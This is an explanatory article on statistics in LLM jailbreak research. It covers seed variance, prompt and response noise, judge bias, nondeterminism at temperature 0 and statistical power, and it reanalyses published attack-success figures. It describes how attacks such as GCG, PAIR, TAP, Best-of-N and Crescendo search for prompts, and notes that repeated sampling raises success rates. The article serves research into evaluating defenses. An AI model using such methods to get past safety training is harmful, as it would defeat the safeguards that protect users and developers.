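# Seed variance and statistical power in comparisons of LLM attacks and defenses

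## What a comparison of attack success rates claims

Seed variance, or run-to-run noise, is the variation in a result when researchers repeat a procedure and only chance differs between runs. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a true difference of a given size. Both matter for research on attacks and defenses for large language models (LLMs), because claims in that field are usually based on a difference between two success rates, often from a single run on a few hundred prompts or fewer.

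Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to generate text. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and trains the network to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. In post-training, much of which is fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples, the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint is one particular set of trained weights. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the training examples. Repeating the same training recipe with a different seed produces another checkpoint, which behaves somewhat differently.

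Chance also affects the trained model's answers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one. At a sampling temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fictional scene or translate it into a rare language. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for a string of characters to append to the request. A defense is any training, filter or prompt that a developer adds to make such attacks succeed less often. Developers tend to combine several defenses. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers that block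 harmful requests, along with access controls, safety training and monitoring. The second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes the same strategy across the industry, and cites falling success rates for one family of attacks as a sign that training methods have improved.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests in a prompt set, a list of harmful requests, for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge finds harmful. To measure it, researchers run the attack on each request and pass the model's answers to the judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model. Prompt sets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and cites papers that used subsets of 159, 100, 50 and even 40.

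### Ten failures against twenty

Suppose researchers test two defenses with the same attack, judge and 100 prompts. The attack breaks defense X on 10 prompts and defense Y on 20. X's attack success rate is half of Y's, and a paper introducing X would probably highlight the 10% as the better result.

The usual first step is to ask how far each rate could have strayed from the truth by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw of 100 prompts would have given a somewhat different rate, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one that such luck produces. For a score that is either 0 or 1 on each prompt, with a measured rate *p* on *n* prompts, the formula is

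standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 percentage points, for X and 4 percentage points for Y. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 4% to 16% for X and from about 12% to 28% for Y. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. For a given number of prompts, the intervals are widest when the rate is near one half. For 75 successes on 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

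A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two defenses were truly equal. Researchers usually compute it from the gap divided by its standard error. Under the conventions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a gap of more than one standard error is very weak evidence, because it happens by chance 32% of the time. A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors happens by chance 5% of the time, which is the customary threshold for "statistically significant", and a gap of more than 5 happens less than once in a million times.

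The p-value for the gap between X and Y is almost exactly 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on the choice of test and on how often both defenses fail on the same prompts. A p-value above 0.05 would not show that X and Y are equally good, because an experiment of this size would miss a true gap of ten points about half the time.

### Estimates and estimands

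All of this assumes that each defense has one "true rate" and that everyone knows what it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates go wrong in making this assumption. The paper starts with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. That 0.65 exceeds 0.40 is an indisputable descriptive claim about the people in the trial. A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs an inferential claim about a wider population of patients. For that claim, the two percentages are only estimates, and the true survival rates in the wider population are the estimands, the quantities being estimated. Calling the new treatment "superior" also makes an evaluative claim, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right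 thing to care about, whatever the side effects or the cost.

Comparisons of attack success rates have the same structure. "The attack broke X on 10 of these prompts and Y on 20" is descriptive, while "X is the safer defense" is inferential and evaluative, and compares two estimands that nobody has observed. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such a comparison is meaningful if the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates are valid measurements of those estimands.

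Nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In jailbreak research something close to it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart a comparison from 2023 in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for GCG. For GCG they generated a single answer per request. For their own attack they generated 392, under 49 sampling configurations, and had a scoring model pick the most promising. If each answer succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request on which one answer succeeds 1% of the time then yields a success in 392 tries with probability 0.98. The two rates answer different questions, and no number of extra prompts would bring them together. (In an experiment of their own, Chouldechova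 and colleagues reached a high rate by repeated sampling with no jailbreak at all.)

The 10 and the 20 could mislead in the same way if the researchers had allowed the attacker one try against X and five against Y. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) and the sampling protocol. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

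### Chance error and systematic error

The choice of prompts can make an attack success rate an invalid measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that one benchmark presents as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the rules for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were not violations. A success rate on these requests is therefore a poor measure of a model's tendency to break OpenAI's rules.

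It can also fail at the judge. Let α be the true success rate, let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that researchers will see on average is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Although the judge is equally accurate on both systems, its errors lower the first system's measured rate and raise the second's.

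X and Y could differ for the same reason. Suppose both truly fail on 10% of prompts and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from either. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers under X and 12% of those under Y, the expected measured failure rates are about 10% and 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often marked Claude 2.1's characteristic way of answering safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks and found that the one ranked first under a keyword judge came last under a language-model judge.

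Errors like these are systematic, meaning they push the result in the same direction each time. Chance error varies in direction, so it shrinks as researchers add data, though halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Adding prompts doesn't reduce a systematic error. Because standard errors and p-values account only for chance error, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, and a larger experiment can make the mistake look better supported.

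Whether a nuisance does harm often depends on the design of the comparison. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable set-ups that differed slightly in chat template, character filtering and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. If researchers test X and Y under the same set-up, much of this effect may cancel. But if they test X themselves and copy Y's rate from an earlier paper, the difference between the two rates may include a shift of that size.

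### A ladder of claims

Even if the estimands match and the judge makes no mistakes, "X beats Y" can mean several things. Each meaning is broader than the one before and depends on an additional source of chance.

| Claim: X beats Y ... | Chance variation it adds | What reduces that variation |
|---|---|---|
| on these prompts, on the checkpoints tested | sampled answers, random choices in the attack | more answers per prompt, more attack runs |
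| on new prompts of the same kind | the choice of prompts | more prompts |
| after a new training run of each defense | fine-tuning seeds | more training runs per defense |
| on models from a new pretraining run of the same data | pretraining seeds | more pretraining runs |

The claim about these prompts and these checkpoints is the easiest to support. If the attack has no random element and the temperature is 0, the difference between 10 and 20 is a fact and needs no error bar. Most tests involve some randomness. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, the classification of the answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some of that variation comes from the changes in temperature, so the figure overstates the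 effect of chance alone. Testing only at temperature 0 removes sampling noise, but it also changes the estimand if users will use the model at another setting. Miller advises against it unless temperature 0 is the object of study.

The attack's own random choices can be a worse problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied combinations of defenses, and one of its targets resembles the example here, since the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests. The paper measured how far repeated runs of the attack agreed on which requests succeeded, using a correlation scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The first two runs correlated at 0.504 and supported a clear conclusion. A third run correlated with them at only 0.237 and 0.171, and the results no longer supported that conclusion.

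Few readers care about exactly these 100 prompts, because real attackers will write their own. *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard errors of 3 and 4 points calculated above apply to claims about the wider universe of prompts and are too large for claims about only these 100.

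Both claims still concern particular checkpoints. A paper that proposes a defense is normally meant to recommend a method that others can apply with the same benefit. In *The MultiBERTs*, a study of the earlier language model BERT, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the artifact, meaning the one model that researchers tested, from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random choices, and treated the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the test sample as separate sources of uncertainty. Testing a single artifact doesn't show how much the procedure's results vary, however many questions the test includes.

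The effect of changing the fine-tuning seed varies from case to case. In the most extreme example in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), using a second seed for three safety-training recipes changed the rate of unsafe answers by at most 2.3 points and the rate of needless refusals by up to 8 points. A defense that consists only of a fixed instruction to the model involves no training, so it doesn't have this source of chance.

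The broadest claim covers models that a developer has yet to pretrain. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training under two seeds, which produced 150 models. Two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while two from different runs on the same data agreed less well (0.811). The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models broke, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. The models are small, at one billion parameters, and the study compares datasets, so it does not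 measure how often a new pretraining run would reverse the order of two defenses. If researchers apply both defenses to the same pretrained model, some of this variation will drop out of the difference.

Whether the gap between X and Y is statistically significant can depend on whether the claim is about two checkpoints or two training methods. Standard errors from independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For new prompts on fixed checkpoints, the standard error of the gap is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, so the 10-point gap is 2 standard errors. Suppose retraining either defense typically moves its true rate by 4 points, roughly what the spread between 0.73 and 0.82 suggests. For a claim about the training methods, with one run of each, the standard error rises to √(5² + 4² + 4²), or about 7.5 points, and the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Raising the number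 of prompts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the prompts' contribution from 5 points to 0.5, but the gap is still only about 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold. If retraining moved the rates by 2 points, closer to the unsafe-answer rates in *Safety for Whom?*, the gap with 10,000 prompts would be 3.5 standard errors. A company choosing which of the two finished checkpoints to release can ignore the retraining term, but researchers who recommend X as a method need several training runs to estimate it.

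## Noise from the choice of prompts and from sampled answers

A model may refuse one harmful request every time and comply with another half the time, so each prompt in a test has its own probability of yielding a harmful answer. The measured rate of harmful answers varies by chance for two reasons. Prompt noise comes from testing on a finite set of prompts, since some sets happen to contain more prompts that often yield harmful answers. Response noise arises because the model can answer the same prompt differently on each try. Sida Wang, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise and shows how they add up.

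### Splitting the variance

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the attack obtains a harmful answer on prompt *i*, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities over the whole population of prompts. A harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. For one random answer to one random prompt, the variance of the score (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p* − *p*². Adding and subtracting the average of *p*ᵢ² splits it into two parts:

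*p*(1 − *p*) = [average of *p*ᵢ² − *p*²] + [average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

The first bracket is the variance of *p*ᵢ from prompt to prompt, or prompt variance. The second is the variance of a coin flip with probability *p*ᵢ, averaged over prompts, or response variance. This is the law of total variance applied to a yes-or-no score. If researchers collect *K* answers to each of *N* prompts, averaging the answers divides the response variance by *K*, and averaging over prompts divides everything by *N*:

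standard error = √( (prompt variance + response variance / *K*) / *N* ).

Suppose the attack on defense Y from the earlier example never works on 60% of prompts, works on 40% of tries for another 30% of prompts, and works on 80% of tries for the remaining 10%. The true failure rate is then 20%, and the average of *p*ᵢ² is 0.112. This gives a prompt variance of 0.112 − 0.04 = 0.072 and a response variance of 0.20 − 0.112 = 0.088, which add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, as expected.

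| Prompts (*N*) | Answers per prompt (*K*) | Standard error for a claim about these prompts | Standard error for a claim about new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 25 | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

Response noise is the only source of error in a claim about these 100 prompts, so researchers can make the estimate as precise as they like by collecting more answers. For a claim about new prompts, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.072/100), about 2.7 points, unless they also add prompts.

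For the same total number of answers, then, it is better to use more prompts with fewer answers each. But each new prompt can require a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, with its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the network) for each prompt it attacks. Generating an answer takes about one pass per token (a word or piece of a word), so 25 answers of 500 tokens each would add 12,500 passes, about 5% of the number used by the attack. Extra answers therefore add little computation here, and in the example the first few cut the standard error by a quarter.

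Researchers who collect several answers per prompt can easily get the error bar wrong. If they treat five answers to each of 100 prompts as 500 independent trials, they get a standard error of 1.8 points instead of the correct 3.0. Researchers also cannot separate the two variances with only one answer per prompt. With a few answers per prompt, the measured success rates of individual prompts vary more than the true *p*ᵢ, because each includes some response noise. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the variance of the answers within each prompt, averaging it over prompts, dividing by *K* − 1 and subtracting the result from the variance of the measured rates. Wang tested this on differences between two models, with five answers to each mathematics problem, and found that the uncorrected estimate was about 70% off even with 2,000 problems.

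The formula also explains an odd result about temperature. On a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that response noise was the larger part at temperature 0.8 and prompt noise the larger part at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. For a yes-or-no score the total depends only on the average rate. Lowering the temperature pushes each *p*ᵢ towards 0 or 1, which turns response noise into prompt noise. If defense Y still failed on 20% of prompts at temperature 0, but always on the same ones, the prompt variance would be the full 0.16. The standard error for new prompts would then stay at 4 points however many answers the researchers collected, whereas at the higher temperature they could get it down to 2.7. (Wang's measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, not from harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same for both.)

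### How many prompts there are

The usual 100 to 500 prompts, and the subsets of as few as 40, leave a lot of prompt noise. For a success rate near one half and one answer per prompt, a 95% interval is about 15 points either side of the measured rate with 40 prompts, 10 points with 100, and 8 points with 150, as in the earlier example of 75 successes. Among the public sets that Beyer and colleagues list, JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful prompts, StrongREJECT 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520. Even with all of AdvBench, the interval would extend more than 4 points each way.

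Larger prompt sets have other problems. CoCoNot has 3,528 harmful prompts, but some ask for things that not every developer forbids. HarmfulQA has 1,920, many of which share a template, such as a question about how to use some academic field for a harmful end. Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if the 1,920 prompts formed 96 groups of 20 and all the prompts in a group always had the same outcome, they would provide no more information than 96 prompts, and the standard formula would make the error bar far too narrow.

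Beyer and colleagues give an example of what this means for a published claim. OpenAI researchers had reported that the company's o1 model beat earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring the published chart. On the harmless requests, o1 did the right thing on 232 of 250 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 222. A gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.12, so on this public set the second half of the claim wasn't established, although larger internal tests also supported it. (Their calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts; a paired comparison can be more sensitive.)

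Small prompt sets are sometimes enough to show that a defense has failed. Beyer and colleagues point to work that convincingly showed very high attack success rates with only 50 prompts. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 93% to 100%. But 50 prompts are nearly useless for distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 15% one.

### Why answers flip while the average stays put

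Larsen's study is the most direct measurement of response noise on harmful requests. It used 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every request under five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A language-model judge then classified the 70,080 answers.

Across all 20 settings, 18% to 28% of prompts changed category at least once. When only the seed changed, the range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The 18% to 28% range also depends on treating partial compliance as its own category. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed category under this three-way scheme, compared with 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. An attack success rate is a yes-or-no measure, so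 the 17.8% and 11.4% figures are the relevant ones.

The flips were concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen grouped the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore show more response noise than one without them.

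Larsen also measured how often the verdict on one answer matches the majority verdict on all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, the two agreed 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, one answer agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and in 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures probably slightly overstate how reliable a single answer is, because it is one of the answers used to determine the majority.

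A success rate from single answers is typically off by less than 7.5 points, because the wrong verdicts go in both directions and largely cancel. Suppose that, of 876 prompts, a quarter (219) succeed half the time and the model always refuses the rest. About 110 prompts then change their verdict between one run and the next. But the number of successes in a run has a standard deviation of only √(219 × 0.25), or 7.4 prompts, so the success rate typically differs from its average by about 0.8 points.

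Larsen's data allow a similar calculation for a real model. Llama 3.1 8B flipped most at temperature 1, where 92.6% of answers still fell into their prompt's most common category. This limits the response variance to about 0.086, so response noise in a yes-or-no rate measured once on all 876 prompts is at most about 1 percentage point. On 100 prompts the limit is 2.9 points, which matters when the gap being measured is five or ten points. Response noise also averages out across prompts only if the answers to different prompts vary independently. A new checkpoint can shift the answers to many prompts in the same direction, which changes the average.

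The number of prompts that ever flip is a poor guide to the noise in an average, because it grows with the number of tries. A prompt that breaks 5% of the time has a 64% chance of breaking at least once in 20 tries, but it adds very little to the variance. The count matters more for an attacker who can ask again. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one full compliance. For the median combination, the expected number of tries to get one was two.

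A majority verdict measures a different quantity from the success rate. In the example with defense Y, the attack works on 40% of tries for 30% of the prompts. A majority vote over many answers would count all of those prompts as safe and report a failure rate of 10%, although 20% of answers are harmful. Averaging the answers reduces the noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

### What remains at temperature 0

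Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak research generates answers at temperature 0. Answers to the same prompt often still vary at this setting, although it is meant to make them identical. In Larsen's runs at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order usually changes with the number of requests a server processes at once. Servers process requests from many users together, in batches, and the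 programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU) choose an order of addition to suit the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. The article rejects the common explanation that results usually vary because the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice returns the same answers twice.

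He asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. With GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these programs.

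Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the tokens a small Qwen model chose when it processed text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all among the 4.3% where the top two tokens' scores were closest. In a comparison of number formats on one GPU, 320 choices changed in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, and such a change is more likely in a long answer.

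The effect of hardware and batch size on a score depends on the task. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, the accuracy of a model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9 points on a short mathematics competition and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviations were 1.9 and 0.9 points. The variation nearly vanished in 32-bit arithmetic.

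Batch conditions seem to have a small effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. Automated scoring showed a change on 0.51% of the safety items. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases by hand and found only 17 real changes in behavior, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automated scorer had labeled differently. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and more answers changed from compliance to refusal than from refusal to compliance. When Kadadekar reran 55 items that had flipped earlier, 22 flipped again on the ordinary software and none did with batch-independent arithmetic.

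These rates are well below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0. The two studies count different things, since Larsen looked for any change among five answers and used three categories. Noise in the judge probably explains part of the gap too, since at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge giving different verdicts on identical texts. On present evidence, batching can often change what a model writes, but it rarely turns a refusal into a harmful answer. For models with short answers, it should therefore change an attack success rate much less than the choice of prompts does. This is less clear for models that reason at length before they refuse, given what Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics.

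Rounding also has some effect at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shift noticeably between runs, but those near 0 or 1 hardly change. At higher temperatures, these shifts add to the ordinary randomness of sampling.

### What a fixed seed does

Many researchers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. At temperatures above 0, this makes the software draw the same random numbers on each run, but it doesn't control rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that identical numerical results also require deterministic GPU programs and arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. Yuan and colleagues found that outputs could differ between hardware set-ups under the same seed.

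Even when a fixed seed works perfectly, it only repeats one draw, so it hides the response noise in an estimate without reducing it. Suppose defense Y has a true failure rate of 20% but fails on 26 of 100 prompts under seed 42. Every rerun with that seed will give 26, so the result will look stable even though it is 6 points too high. Seed 43 might have given 17.

Using the same seed for two defenses doesn't make their sampling noise match. Each random number selects a token according to the model's current probabilities. A different system prompt or slightly different weights change those probabilities, and once the two answers diverge, the same random numbers select unrelated words. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model.

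Averaging over several seeds is better, because each seed supplies another answer per prompt. But the spread between runs measures only response noise, since every run uses the same prompts. With five seeds on the 100 prompts in the example, the results would vary by about 3 points. The standard error calculated from that spread would be about 1.3 points, but for a claim about new prompts it should be 3.0 points.

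## Noise from attack runs and from judges

A model can answer the same prompt differently on each try. Most automated jailbreaks add more variation because they generate new prompts on each run. The judge that evaluates the answers can also give the same answer different verdicts, or make the same mistake every time.

### Attacks as random searches

Many attacks are searches with a random element. The program starts from candidate prompts, then repeatedly changes them partly at random, scores the results and keeps the best, until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Some attacks make small edits, some recombine candidates as in biological evolution, and some have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. With a different seed, the search ends with different prompts and may succeed on a different set of requests.

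The variance formula for sampled answers also works here. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that a fresh run of the attack succeeds on request *i*. The variance of *q*ᵢ across requests is the prompt variance, and the average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) is the run variance, which includes any randomness in the answers and the judge. If researchers run the attack twice on the same requests and correlate the two lists of successes and failures, they should get about

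correlation = prompt variance / (prompt variance + run variance).

At a correlation of 0.6, for example, 40% of the variance in a single-run score comes from the run.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured this correlation with an evolutionary attack on 100 requests. Three runs against undefended Vicuna-7B succeeded on about 74% of requests, with an average correlation of 0.620 between pairs of runs, so about 15 of the 100 requests changed outcome from one run to the next. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the attack succeeded on about 15% of requests and the average correlation was 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the attack on the same request. Rerunning the attack on the same 100 requests would typically move the success rate by about 3 points on either model. Averaging three runs on Llama-2 would cut the standard error for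 a claim about new requests from 3.6 points to 2.6.

The study used these correlations as a baseline for testing whether pairs of defenses fail on the same requests. Any two defenses will do so to some extent because some requests are easier to break than others, so a pair's correlation had to exceed the correlation between two runs without any defense. After two runs on Llama-2, none of the 21 pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.504. The third run lowered the baseline to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. But the new baseline was an average of three correlations that were too far apart to support a conclusion either way. On Vicuna, no pair exceeded the baseline after two runs, and five did after three, by at most 0.026.

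An earlier version of the study used the same random seed for different defenses. If neither defense affects the search, both runs produce identical prompts, and the defenses seem to share weaknesses only because the runs used the same seed.

Testing on more requests reduces run noise only if the random variation is independent across requests. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, studied an attack that adds random noise to a model's internal activations, one layer at a time. One of their two overall measures, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer, was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 on three seeds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100 requests. If the variation were independent across requests, the standard deviation between seeds would be at most 5 points, but it was 12. The random draw therefore seems to have made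 many requests easier or harder together, in which case testing on 1,000 requests would not have reduced the noise much.

Gu and colleagues judged this variability "not substantial" and used seed 42, which gave the 0.42, for all their main results. Two comparisons look different with another seed. A version of the attack that computes its noise instead of drawing it at random reached 0.82, against 0.41 for the random version in the main results. Its lead would have been 17 points instead of 41 against the 0.65 from seed 48. The base model, which has had no safety training, scored 0.66 on seed 42 and 0.55 on seed 48, so it was 24 points more vulnerable than the safety-trained model on the first seed and 10 points less vulnerable on the second. The other overall measure, the share of requests that the attack broke in at least one layer, varied much less, from 0.92 to 0.98 for the safety-trained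 model.

### Requiring every verdict to agree

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) is the broadest study of randomness in both attacks and judges. It tested four attacks: Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request; PAIR and TAP, which have a language model revise the prompt; and Crescendo, which works through a conversation of several turns. Each attack ran under five seeds, using requests from JailbreakBench, against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, served as judges.

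The paper proposes a metric called Consistency for Attack Success. The judge evaluates the same answer *k* times, and the attack counts as successful only if the judge labels the answer harmful every time. If the judge labels answer *i* harmful with probability *h*ᵢ, the expected success rate is the average of *h*ᵢ^*k*. With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary attack success rate.

| What Monteuuis and colleagues changed | Effect on the success rate |
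|---|---|
| Verdicts required, from 1 to 10 | falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge's temperature, from 0 to 1 | falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Target model's temperature, from 0 to 1 | moves by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Attack seed | varies by up to 20 points in most cases, 50 in the worst |
| Verdicts required during the attack's own search, from 1 to 10 | rises by 12 to 30 points when the final test requires ten verdicts |

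At a judge temperature of 0, requiring ten verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one, so the 12 to 24 points came entirely from the judge's randomness. The 54-point fall was for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%, with ten verdicts required. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of single-verdict rates, which contradicts its own results.)

A fairly small amount of randomness can produce a fall of that size. Suppose that raising the temperature lowers the chance of a "harmful" verdict from 100% to about 90.6% for each answer that the judge flagged at temperature 0. The success rate from a single verdict would then be 78% instead of 86%. For each of those answers, the chance that all ten verdicts are "harmful" would be 0.906¹⁰, or 37%, which would lower the ten-verdict rate to 32%.

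Requiring ten harmful verdicts lowers the measured success rate whether or not the answers are really harmful. If the judge recognizes a harmful answer 90% of the time, the ten-verdict rule counts it as a success only 35% of the time. The fall in the rate therefore doesn't by itself support Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single verdicts overstate attack success. The ten-verdict rule is useful for finding which answers a judge flags reliably. To reduce noise in an ordinary success rate, researchers can average the verdicts or set the judge's temperature to 0.

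PAIR did best throughout, followed by TAP and then Best-of-N, so the paper says that researchers who only want a ranking need not report the attack seed. The evidence is thin, because the seed test used only 10 prompts and each one is worth 10 points. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time and its run noise makes up the same share of the variance as in the Vicuna experiment, five runs on 10 prompts would typically span about 18 points by chance, close to the 20 that Monteuuis and colleagues found. Five runs on 100 prompts would span about 6. The paper's appendix computes its confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 independent trials. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful prompts, so those intervals are far too narrow.

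### Random judge error and judge bias

Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts reduces its random error but not its bias. Some random error remains at temperature 0. The grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* changed its verdict in 4.7% of 6,474 repeated readings. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five language models to judge records of AI agents' actions and found that 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. A disagreement rate of 4.7% adds about 1.5 percentage points of noise to a success rate measured on 100 answers. The attack usually adds more noise than the judge. In the layered-safeguards study, two sets of majority-vote verdicts on the same answers correlated at 0.926, compared with 0.620 for two runs of the attack.

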